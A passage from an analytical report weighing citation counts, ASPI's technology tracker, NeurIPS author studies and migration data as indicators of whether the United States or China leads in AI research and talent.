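|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| American lead | 31 | 24 | 16 | 5 |

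The American decline is steadier than the Chinese rise. China gained eight papers in three years, seven of them in 2024. Other countries gained too, and Australia went from 6 to 14. Luck also affects which strong papers become famous. If each year's list were a random draw from a larger pool of strong papers, the standard error on a change over the period would be about seven papers. The American fall of 18 is too large to attribute to luck, but luck could easily explain the Chinese rise of 8.

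The margin also depends on whether Hong Kong is counted with China. Stanford HAI lists it separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If six or more of those had no mainland co-author, China and Hong Kong together were already ahead.

Joint work complicates these comparisons more than it complicates comparisons of paper counts. CSET found that American-Chinese collaborations made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019, but only about 5% of all AI papers. Under whole counting, about a quarter of the highly cited papers credited to each country are therefore also credited to the other.

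### Is China's lead only volume?

Hung found that China has a larger share of highly cited AI papers than of all AI papers, which contradicts the common claim that it leads only in volume. He calls a paper high-impact if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. In 2025, among the 11 countries and the European Union that he compared, China had about 48% of high-impact papers and about 38% of all papers. The United States had 13% to 14% of high-impact papers and 15% to 16% of all papers, and India had about 8% and 13%. With the formula above adapted to a 25% threshold, about 32% of Chinese papers were high-impact, compared with 22% of American and 15% of Indian papers.

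This result deserves limited weight because the top quarter is a low bar and the 2025 data look unreliable. In the same dataset, the average Chinese AI paper has about 38 citations for 2025, and the average American one has 15. If these figures cover papers published in 2025, as the long decline in the American series suggests, the Chinese papers averaged 38 citations within about a year. The leading-journal articles in Qiu and colleagues' data, many of them ten or twenty years old, had a median of 27. The records of recent Chinese papers are probably wrong in some way, and the same error could affect the 48%.

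Stanford HAI's citation figures also suggest the opposite, although they come from the same database. In 2024 China produced 17.8% of AI papers and received 20.6% of citations, while the United States produced 7.3% and received 12.6%. By these figures, the average American paper received about 50% more citations than the average Chinese paper.

The Nikkei count uses Elsevier data, so it is a partly independent check. China published 43,000 AI papers in 2021, and 7,401 (17%) were in the top 10%. If Elsevier drew that top 10% from AI papers alone, Chinese papers did considerably better than average. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports that Digital Science, using a third database, also found China ahead in both citation attention and volume.

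The claim that American research has more impact than Chinese research is wrong as usually stated. China has had more papers than the United States among the most-cited 10% since about 2019. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because the average American paper may be cited more and the United States still has more of the 100 most-cited papers.

### Citations from home

Defenders of the volume argument have a better reply, which is that Chinese authors cite one another. Qiu and colleagues measured this across 20 scientific fields. Large countries would receive many citations from home even if authors ignored nationality, so they subtracted what one would expect from size alone:

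home bias = (citations from home / all citations received) − (country's share of the world's papers).

Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, while American articles received 37.1% of theirs from the United States. Home bias, which is this percentage minus the country's share of papers, was 42.3 percentage points for China and 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest home bias of any major country in 18 of the 20 fields, and its bias had grown from 28.5 points in 2000. Geographic distance and language did not explain it. Adjusting citation totals for home bias moved China from second place in the world to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

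That ranking pools articles from 2000 to 2021, so it understates China's current position. Over those years, China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%, and in computer science from 2.4% to 42.5%. The study also leaves out the conferences where much AI research appears, but the home bias in AI seems to be about as large. CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI papers received 35% of their citations from abroad, so 65% came from within China. China published about 21% of the world's AI papers in 2020, according to the OECD. The formula then gives a home bias of about 44 points.

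Home bias can also make a country appear to have more impact because it publishes more papers. Chinese authors favour Chinese work, so an extra 10,000 Chinese papers raise the citation counts of Chinese papers in particular, and push some of them into the top 10%. If authors ignored nationality, the extra citations would be spread over everyone's earlier work, and no country's share would change much.

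Excess home citations probably don't explain China's whole lead. Subtracting them leaves China with about 58 of every 100 citations it receives and the United States with 84, a discount of roughly a third for China relative to the United States. In Hung's figures, China's share of high-impact papers is more than three times the American share. Even if those figures are inflated, a discount of a third would not close that gap, although it could easily have closed the gap in the top 1% a few years ago. In the top 100, where the United States is still ahead, the same discount would widen its lead.

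A country's share of the top 10% most-cited papers is even less closely linked to frontier models because it counts papers on all topics equally. When CSET grouped papers by topic, China's highly cited work was concentrated in general computer vision and in surveillance and industrial uses, while America's was concentrated in new deep learning methods, including transformers and deep reinforcement learning, which led more directly to today's leading models.

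### Why citations lag

Citations take years to accumulate. In *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, Poleg waits three years before counting a year's papers, so the chart ends in 2022, with China ahead. Those papers came out before GPT-4, and by the end of 2025 the frontier had risen 29 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three-year wait is also much longer than the usual gap between the two countries, which is about seven months. More recent citation counts can still change, as Stanford HAI warns about its top 100 papers. The warning applies most to 2024, when China gained seven papers.

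Papers also gain citations by being useful to other authors, which is different from advancing the frontier. The paper that introduced Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights during training, has a huge number of citations because nearly every team that trains a network uses the method. Survey papers are cited often because authors need something to cite in their introductions. A country could raise its share of top-cited papers by writing good surveys without getting closer to building a leading model.

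The most serious problem with using citations to predict capability is that capability also produces citations. When a company releases a strong model, researchers around the world test it, build on it and cite the report that describes it, and the report enters the top 1% because the model succeeded. A country's top-cited share this year therefore partly reflects its frontier lag in earlier years. A simple correlation between the two would make citations look more predictive than they are, and only a comparison with the persistence baseline can show whether citations improve the prediction.

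### The Allen Institute's 2019 projection

*China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 study by Cady and Etzioni at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, projected when China would pass the United States in highly cited AI papers. They took more than two million papers from Microsoft's academic database and ranked each year's papers by citations. The American share of the top 10% fell from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5%. They fitted a straight line to the last five years of each country's share and extended the lines forward. The lines crossed in 2019 for the top 50% of papers, in early 2020 for the top 10%, and in 2025 for the top 1%.

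Cady and Etzioni used a rough method to assign institutions to countries. An institution counted as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or its name contained one of a list of Chinese words and cities. Alibaba therefore counted as American, and so would DeepMind in London. They checked how much this mattered and found that fewer than 2% of Chinese papers and 5.2% of American ones had a .com affiliation.

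Cady and Etzioni's predicted date for the top 10% of papers was very accurate. Nikkei and Elsevier found that China passed the US in 2019, at most a year before the predicted date, and CSET found parity in the top 5% in the same year. The predicted date for the top 1% was probably at least three years too late, since Shukla reports a two-to-one Chinese lead in 2022. That ratio is provisional because Shukla's article appeared in January 2023, when papers from 2022 had had little time to collect citations. Cady and Etzioni had warned that their results might understate China's rise because citations lag, and the error was in that direction.

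RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) cited the 2025 date as background to a forecasting question about American and Chinese highly cited papers. The question was one of several measures meant to track the future relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. If Shukla's ratio is right, China had taken the lead within about a year.

The American lead over China in Stanford HAI's top 100 papers fell from 31 to 24, 16 and then 5 over four years. A straight line fitted in the same way falls by about 8.6 papers a year and reaches zero before the end of 2025. China should therefore lead in the top 100 papers published in 2025, though four data points are a weak basis for a forecast.

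The projection did well at forecasting papers, but that does not mean a country's papers predict its AI models. China has led in the most-cited 10% of papers since 2019, yet every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Cady and Etzioni made no prediction about models, and they noted that American researchers were still firmly ahead in best-paper awards at the main conferences.

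### The Australian tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, treats highly cited papers as a sign of what a country will be able to build. Its Critical Technology Tracker began in 2023 with 44 technologies, and China led in 37 of them. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist, reports that China leads in 69 of 74 technologies in the latest edition, from 2026, up from 66 a year earlier.

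For each technology, ASPI searches a database of publications, takes the 10% most cited papers from each year of a five-year window, and divides the credit for each paper among its authors. It also rates the risk that one country will gain a monopoly. The risk is high if the leading country has at least eight of the top ten institutions and at least three times as many high-impact papers as the runner-up (ASPI, 2024). Four AI technologies now have a high rating, including machine learning, which had a low one in the first edition.

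The rating is sensitive to how ASPI defines an institution. In 2024 it split the University of California into its campuses. The first edition treated the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 116 institutes, as one organisation, and the academy still ranks first in 30 technologies. ASPI also keeps its search terms secret so that nobody can game future editions, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

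Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023), in *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, the project's first report, base their case for prediction mainly on patents. Patents cite 80% of papers in the top 0.01% by citations, 60% in the top 0.1% and 40% in the top 1%, but almost none in the bottom half. This is good evidence that highly cited papers feed into inventions. But the tracker counts the top 10% of papers, partly because some technologies have too few papers for a narrower cut, and the share cited in patents falls by half between the top 0.01% and the top 1%. Patents are also a poor guide to frontier models, for the reasons given in the previous section.

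The tracker has had some successes. Iran ranked fourth in high-impact drone research between 2011 and 2015, before its drones became widely known. But ASPI chose this example after the fact, and a fair test would count every country that ranked in the top five and check how many went on to build the technology. Gaida and colleagues also argue that the tracker would have made China's hypersonic missile test of August 2021 less surprising, because China had 48% of high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines. That share covers papers from 2018 to 2022, some of which appeared after the test.

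Critics use the same engines as a counterexample. China's share of this research reached about 75% in 2025, according to ASPI's *Research* page. But Chinese engines still fall short of the best American and European ones in performance, reliability and durability, says David Lin, a technology strategist interviewed in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025). Gaida and colleagues had conceded in 2023 that building reliable engines takes different skills from research. In *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, Zhang (2023) argues more broadly that research output and the ability to innovate are different things, and puts the share of Chinese university research that industry takes up at under 4%. Zhang and Wang Yanbo, a policy researcher quoted by You, add that citation counts favour countries with many researchers. ASPI's report acknowledges that too, but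 the tracker doesn't correct for it.

In AI hardware, as with engines, the country that leads in research does not lead in supply. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* ranks China first in research on AI hardware and accelerators for 2021 to 2025, with a high risk of monopoly. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and Google and Amazon much of the rest, while Huawei's share is small but growing. The tracker is no better a predictor outside the two leading countries. India ranks in the top five for 56 of the 74 technologies and France for two, yet France's best recent AI model is better than India's. Most of those technologies have nothing to do with AI, so this comparison is only suggestive.

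How well the tracker predicted AI leadership depends on the category. In the first edition, covering 2018 to 2022, China led in machine learning and in AI algorithms and hardware, while the United States led in natural language processing, with Google as the top institution. American companies then built the best language models, which a forecaster would have predicted correctly from the language processing ranking but not from the machine learning one. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) introduced a category for generative AI, which China led with a high risk of monopoly.

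In the 2026 edition, China also took the lead in natural language processing, where the United States had been narrowly ahead. If highly cited papers are a leading indicator, Chinese language models should eventually overtake American ones. ASPI doesn't say how many years ahead its tracker is meant to predict, so an American lead in 2028 or 2030 would not disprove the forecast.

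## Where leading researchers work and move

In 2019 MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied the Chinese economy, looked up who had written the papers at a leading AI conference. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* presented the result as a brain drain from China. Seven years later, The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported on a study of the same conference. It found that 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34.2% in the United States, compared with 27.1% and 46.4% in 2022.

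Counts of researchers have one advantage over counts of papers for forecasting, which is that a developer can read another country's papers the day they appear but can't hire its researchers so easily. But the results depend heavily on who counts as a top researcher, which country a person is counted as coming from, and whether a figure measures where people are or how many moved.

### From a list of authors to a national share

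The conference is NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the most selective in machine learning. An analyst takes the authors of its accepted papers, looks up where each one took a first degree, went to graduate school and now works, and adds up the results by country. Let O be the number of authors who took their first degree in a country, W the number who now work or study there, and S the number who did both. Then

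share of talent = W / all authors in the sample

retention rate = S / O

net gain = W − O.

MacroPolo first tried the method on the 2018 conference, where 1,087 of the 3,824 authors had Chinese surnames. Its *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) reports that staff researched a random 69 of the 1,087. From this sample they estimated that about a quarter of all authors were Chinese-born, and that 59% of the Chinese-born worked at American institutions. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7.8 points, which is about right for the share of the 69 who were Chinese-born, but the margin for the 59% should be about 12 points. The finding that 78% of Chinese researchers with American graduate degrees stayed in the United States is based on 14 people, 11 of whom stayed.

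The pilot also set rules that still affect the results. Country of origin means the country of a researcher's first degree, although the pilot used the high school's location when available. A student from Shanghai who goes to college in California may therefore count as American. The pilot assigned employers to countries by headquarters, so it counted Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing as American.

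That laboratory produced the paper on deep residual networks, a design that most generative AI models now use. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article, cites the journal Nature as saying that the paper is the most cited of this century. Under the headquarters rule, the researchers counted as American talent when they wrote it, although they worked in Beijing.

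For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) counts researchers as American if their institution is headquartered in the United States, but uses physical location to report where Chinese-origin researchers live. The American total includes current graduate students. MacroPolo calculated that losing all international students would cut the number of students by more than 60% and the whole American pool by nearly 20%, which implies that about three in ten of the people counted as working in the United States were still students. Many of them had not yet decided where to make a career.

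### The series from 2019 to 2025

MacroPolo repeated the study for the 2022 conference. After it closed in 2025, Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the series. The Carnegie edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers the 2025 conference and keeps the earlier definitions. The table compares the editions.

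| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 34–37% | not given | 57% | 69% |
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 2,671 | 5,823 |

Two sets of figures circulate for 2022 because the Carnegie Endowment seems to have recalculated them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses the original 42% and 28%, and notes that MacroPolo's 2022 study did not report how many Chinese-origin researchers stayed in China. The Carnegie Endowment reports that number for 2022, so its staff must have gone back to the individual records or collected new ones. The share with a Chinese first degree changed from 47% to 46%.

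A change in how the analysts treat multinational companies would fit the pattern. Counting researchers at Google DeepMind in London and Microsoft in Beijing under the United States would raise the American share by several points and slightly lower China's. Dropping authors whose employer is unknown would not fit, because it would raise both shares. A new sample might also explain the gap, since a random sample of several hundred people has a margin of error of about four points.

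The American decline between 2022 and 2025 is 8 points with MacroPolo's baseline and 12 with Carnegie's. China's gain is about 13 points with either. If both countries' figures changed at a steady rate between the two conferences, China passed the United States around the end of 2024 with MacroPolo's baseline and in early 2025 with Carnegie's.

The 2025 edition covers far more people than its predecessors, but they may be less representative. MacroPolo sampled 675 authors for 2019, while Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors for 2025. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the data came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. AI tools processed the records and people checked the results. The sample seems to consist of authors with complete histories rather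 than a random 40%.

With 10,280 people in the sample, random error is only about one point, but the 15,400 untraced authors could differ from those in the sample. China leads the United States by 6.4 points in the sample, or about 660 people, so the two countries would be level overall if the United States led by just 4.3 points among the untraced authors. The Economist's separate analysis of the same conference gives some reason to suspect a difference. 凤凰网 reports that The Economist found 51% of authors in 2025 had started out in China, compared with 57% in Carnegie's sample. If 51% is right for all authors, only about 47% of the untraced authors started in China, and the share working there is probably lower than in the sample too.

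The rise in the Chinese-origin share since 2019 is much better supported than the size of the lead in 2025. The Economist and MacroPolo both put that share at 29% in 2019, so two separate counts show a rise of more than 20 points.

Higher retention accounts for only about half of China's gain, although press coverage mostly attributes the gain to researchers staying at home. The rest comes from Chinese universities producing more of the people who get into NeurIPS, wherever they later work. The share of all authors who both started in China and work there rose from 26% in 2022 (46% started in China × 57% retention) to 39% in 2025 (57% × 69%). It would have reached 32% if only retention had changed, and just under 33% if only the share who started in China had changed.

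A country's share of authors can fall even as the number of authors there grows. The conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number working in the United States rose by about 60%, and the number in China more than tripled. For a country that needs a few thousand excellent researchers to build frontier models, the number it has may matter more than its share.

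### What acceptance at NeurIPS certifies

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, because the conference accepts about that proportion of submissions. But the share of papers accepted can differ from the share of researchers who get a paper accepted, because some researchers submit more papers than others. If each submission independently has a 25% chance of acceptance, a researcher whose name is on five submissions has a 76% chance of getting at least one accepted. The method therefore favours people in large groups that submit often. It also gives a student who ran some of the experiments as much weight as the person who had the idea.

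NeurIPS's acceptance rate has stayed fairly steady as the conference has grown. It was 21.6% in 2019, 25.6% in 2022 and 24.5% in 2025, when KrASIA reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 submissions. (Carnegie's higher total of 5,823 papers probably includes the conference's smaller tracks.) Submissions more than tripled between 2019 and 2025, and the number of authors has grown almost sevenfold since 2018. Unless the number of people able to advance the frontier has grown as fast, today's NeurIPS authors are a broader group than those of 2018, and less exclusive than Ma and Yang's comparison with the "Navy Seals" suggests.

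Counting a broad group of researchers probably favours the country whose AI workforce is growing fastest, because its new researchers are more likely to enter that group than the very top. At the 2018 conference, about a quarter of all authors were Chinese-born, but only 10 of the 113 who gave oral presentations were. The organisers reserve these presentations for the best papers. All ten were at American institutions or about to join one. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, the United States was still far ahead as the workplace of the top 2%. The six takeaways in the 2025 edition cover only the broad group, so China has not been shown to have overtaken the United States in the most selective one. Citations follow a similar pattern, with China ahead in the top 10% of papers and the United States still narrowly ahead in the top 100.

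NeurIPS is also only one conference. MacroPolo acknowledged in its pilot that this gives an incomplete picture and that citations, other conferences and machine learning contests should supplement it. The count might miss some of China's strongest researchers, because Chinese researchers lean towards computer vision, which has its own main conferences.

Google employed the most NeurIPS authors in 2022, and in 2025 Peking University came first, followed by Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. Yet companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI classified by sector for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Universities train the people companies hire, so their rise may matter later, but a forecaster can't judge the standing of companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek from the NeurIPS ranking.

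Attendance figures are even weaker evidence. Stanford HAI counts about 101,000 attendees at 16 major AI conferences in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, but doesn't break the totals down by country. The totals include people who joined online, who are hard for organisers to count. Attendance at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, jumped in 2021, probably because the organisers held it online. Attendees also don't have to pass peer review. KrASIA describes the recruiting booths that Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou ran at NeurIPS, and the booth staff count as attendees just as authors do.

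### Retention, net gains and the 30-to-1 ratio

The Carnegie Endowment puts the retention rate at 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe. India's rate is far lower. MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian-origin researchers worked abroad in 2019, but that one in five worked in India in 2022.

Retention rates leave out the people a country attracts, and the United States and China differ most on this. Only 13% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States. Based on the published percentages, about 1,200 of the 3,500 authors working there took their first degree in the country, and the other two-thirds took theirs abroad. That proportion has hardly changed since 2019. Only about 100 of the 4,200 authors working in China took their first degree elsewhere.

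The net gains follow from the same counts. Carnegie's authors write that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729, which sounds like a year's migration. The arithmetic shows otherwise:

- For the United States, 34.2% of 10,280 is about 3,516 people working there. Subtracting 2,145 leaves 1,371, or 13.3% of the sample, which matches the share with American first degrees.
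- For China, 40.6% is about 4,174 people. Adding 1,729 gives 5,903, or 57.4%, which matches the share with Chinese first degrees.

So the net gain is W − O, the difference between two stocks at one date. It adds up every move the authors have made since graduating, including those from twenty years ago. It also covers only the 40% of authors in the sample, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers either country has gained in total.

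The study's most quoted figure is the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States to American-origin researchers working in China, which is 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Ma and Yang present this comparison of where researchers work as a balance of talent "flows", and the confusion has spread. The Straits Times' reprint of a New York Times story, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), carries a summary that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, one in China "made the opposite journey". Readers could easily conclude that 30 people now move to the United States for each one who moves to China.

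The 30-to-1 ratio does not measure this year's moves. KrASIA reports that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had Chinese degrees, and Carnegie found that the share had risen four points by 2025. That implies about 1,500 Chinese-origin authors in the United States and, given the ratio, about 50 American-origin authors in China. Suppose that over the next year 100 of the 1,500 return to China, 50 new ones arrive, and nobody else moves. The net flow would be 50 people towards China, but the ratio would fall only from 30 to 29.

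The fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a change, since so few American-origin researchers work in China. If the 2022 sample was about as large as the 675 of 2019, the 46-to-1 ratio was based on two or three such researchers, and one more would have lowered it to about 33 to 1. Some of the 50 or so American-origin researchers counted in China in 2025 are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned, so the ratio probably overstates how many Americans have moved to China.

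China's retention rate, the share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China, is the study's most useful number for forecasting. It rose from just over a third in 2019 to 57% and then 69%, while the share working in the United States fell from 56% to roughly 25%. Ma and Yang suggest that better jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students both caused the shift. They can't separate the two effects with their data, which matters for prediction because the US government could reverse the visa rules in a year.

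### Why other datasets show different migration

Stanford HAI publishes migration figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies AI talent from papers, data repositories and released models. Net flow (arrivals minus departures) in the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The values are rolling 12-month averages, and all the 2025 values are multiples of one-twelfth, so they are almost certainly people per month. The American net inflow would then have been about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025.

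Stanford HAI describes the decline as an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of researchers and developers "moving to" the United States. This is a misreading, because the figure is a net flow, which also falls when more people leave. If 1,000 people arrive and 600 leave each month, the net flow is 400. If departures rise to 950, it falls to 50, even though arrivals have not changed. Zeki's published totals do not show how much of the decline comes from fewer arrivals.

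The drop may also look steeper than it was. Zeki finds people through their work, so someone who moved in late 2025 may not appear in the new country until their next paper or model comes out. Missing moves would lower the recent counts of both arrivals and departures, and so shrink the net flow. The same delay affects the latest paper counts. It probably doesn't explain a fall of more than 90%, but part of the 80% fall in the final year could disappear as later work comes out.

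China is the largest gap in Zeki's data, because the company covers only talent outside the country. About four in ten American-based NeurIPS authors took their first degree in China, so the dataset leaves out the most important source of foreign talent. India had the largest net outflow in Zeki's figures for 2025, at 16.9 a month, but China's might well have been larger. The dataset also leaves out China as a destination, so it cannot show whether the United States is losing people to China.

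America's pool of AI talent is also so large that migration changes it slowly. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so a net inflow of 312 adds 0.14% a year, and even the peak inflow added less than 2%. The count depends on the definition. Digital Science counts only 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网. Its figure for China was about 30,000 a year earlier, and some of that increase probably comes from a change in how it counts.

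*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, goes further than Zeki and describes net emigration from the United States. NSDPI tracked people who had published in any of 15 leading AI venues, recording where they trained and later worked. The United States trained about 30% of them until 2016 but has trained less than 20% since 2020, and the proportion who stay after training has fallen steadily since 2009. Among the 36 leading countries, only China trained a growing proportion of its researchers at home.

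Falling retention doesn't imply net emigration. If a country trains 100 researchers, keeps 80 and attracts 40 from abroad, it ends up with 120. If it keeps only 70 and still attracts 40, it has 110, which is more than it trained. NSDPI infers net emigration from the retention rate, so its conclusion holds only if arrivals trained elsewhere do not make up for the losses.

NSDPI's retention figures can still be right even though Carnegie's show an American gain of more than 2,000 people, because the two groups start from different points in a career. The table shows how each approach would treat four typical researchers, assuming that NSDPI means graduate training.

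| Career | First degree compared with employer (Carnegie) | Training compared with employer (NSDPI) | Moves in a given year (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Beijing, doctorate and job in the US | US gain | US retains | Probably nothing, if the first paper came after the move |
| First degree in Beijing, doctorate in the US, job in Beijing | China retains | US loss | US loss, if Zeki records moves to China |
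| First degree and doctorate in Beijing, job in the US | US gain | Outside the US retention rate | US gain, if Zeki records moves from China |
| First degree and doctorate in the US, job in Zurich | US loss | US loss | US loss |

Suppose 100 Chinese students earn doctorates in the United States, and 80 stay while 20 go home. Carnegie's method would record an American gain of 80, NSDPI's would record an American loss of 20, and Zeki's might record the same loss or nothing.

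The best method depends on the question. Comparing where researchers earned their first degrees with where they work now shows how much American AI depends on foreign universities. Yearly moves are better for measuring the effect of a visa rule, provided they include China. NSDPI's approach suits a government deciding whether its doctoral programmes are training a competitor's workforce, although it counts a student who came from Beijing and went back as a loss of American talent.

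Definitions probably also explain why the White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) states that the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers". By first degree, this was already wrong in 2019, when 29% of NeurIPS authors had earned theirs at Chinese universities and 20% at American ones. It could be right if researchers are counted by where they earned their doctorates, since nearly 60% of the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's pilot had gone to graduate school in the United States.

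### One hundred researchers, six years later

The best evidence on whether Chinese researchers are leaving the United States comes from following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample and looked up where each worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdocs.

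With a sample of 100 people, the true rate of staying could be from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% would rule out a mass return. The range also includes MacroPolo's 2020 finding that 88% of Chinese researchers with American graduate training had stayed, and the long-run rate of around 90% that Sheehan and Zhuang cite for Chinese doctoral graduates.

China's share of top researchers nevertheless grew as much as if every researcher of Chinese origin in the United States had gone home. In 2020 MacroPolo calculated what would happen if the United States sent them all back. It would have lost 29% of its top researchers, and in the 2019 data its share would have fallen from 59% to 42% while China's rose from 11% to 28%. MacroPolo found the same shares at the 2022 conference, although very few of the researchers had left. The conference had nearly doubled in size, and many of the new authors had never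 left China.

The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers who had already arrived, but it attracts a smaller proportion of the next generation. Retention of established researchers could therefore stay high for years while the American position weakens, because the effect of fewer new students appears only as the older group retires or moves on. Younger researchers may also behave differently from the 2019 group. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30% return to China. This is one person's impression, but it refers to people who are choosing now.

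Yang Zhilin was one of the ten who left. He earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. He founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023, and its Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-August 2026. If Yang had stayed in the United States, Sheehan and Zhuang would have reported 88 stayers instead of 87, a difference far smaller than the sampling error.

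Retention rates and net gains count every researcher equally, so they don't show how much a loss like this matters. Among the other nine returnees, one founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors. That makes two founders among the ten returnees, compared with three among the 87 who stayed. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so it is only suggestive. If the gap is real, the likely reason is that people return in order to start something, and a small outflow would then take away more ability to build models than its size implies.

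Yang is easy to pick out now that Moonshot has succeeded, but a forecaster looking at the same 100 people in 2019 would have seen many authors with strong records, most of whom have not built a leading model. National averages can't identify the founders, but a list of senior researchers who have trained large models and then changed countries would be short enough to track by name. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, would be on it.

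Conference authors also differ from the staff of frontier developers. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, compared with roughly 42% of American-based NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China. Half of the people on a leaked list of the original staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China. If both figures are right, American developers differ widely in how much they draw on Chinese talent, and OpenAI relied on it much less than the conference data would suggest.

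## How much frontier developers publish

The companies that build the most capable AI models write only a small part of the world's AI papers. Counts of papers, citations and conference authors therefore mostly measure the work of universities and government institutes, and a country can lead on all of them while its companies trail in AI capability. Since about 2021 these counts have reflected company capability even less, because the leading American developers have published less and less about how they build their models.

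### Who writes the papers and who builds the models

According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 91.6% of the notable models of 2025 but only 11.5% of the AI papers of 2024. Universities wrote 68.1% of those papers and government institutions 12.4%. Companies write a larger share of the papers in the two leading countries, about 24.5% in the United States and 18% in China. Those shares work out to roughly 4,600 papers from American companies and 8,200 from Chinese ones.

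Papers by companies have also become rarer among the most cited. Stanford HAI's top 100 included 17 from industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. The fall looks steeper than it is, because Stanford HAI counts papers that companies wrote with universities separately. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, one more than the total in the industry category.

This may explain much of America's decline in the top 100, where American entries fell by 18 between 2021 and 2024 and industry entries fell by 11. Stanford HAI doesn't break down the industry entries by country, but if most of the lost industry entries were American, more than half of the national decline could come from companies that stopped publishing this kind of work.

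Two studies also suggest that industry's share of conference papers began to fall around 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten conferences. The share with recorded industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen noticeably. These five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so the number of company papers probably grew over the decade.

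Coakley and colleagues also found that the share of experimental conference papers that shared both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Notable models became less open over a similar period. In 2020, about as many came with open training code as without, but in 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of 95. Coakley and colleagues suggest that what companies still submit to conferences may be essentially academic research that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, conferences look open partly because companies don't submit their closed work.

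### Ranking companies in 2023

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies on several measures. They chose 25 companies by combining citations with the number of notable AI systems, and dropped two that had qualified only because of a single outlier. From OpenAlex they took 66,175 works that these companies published between January 2010 and June 2023, and counted each work's citations up to the third year after publication. They also compared estimates of the compute used in each company's largest training run. They listed 26 innovations behind large language models, such as the transformer, and checked which of them the ten largest publicly documented models used.

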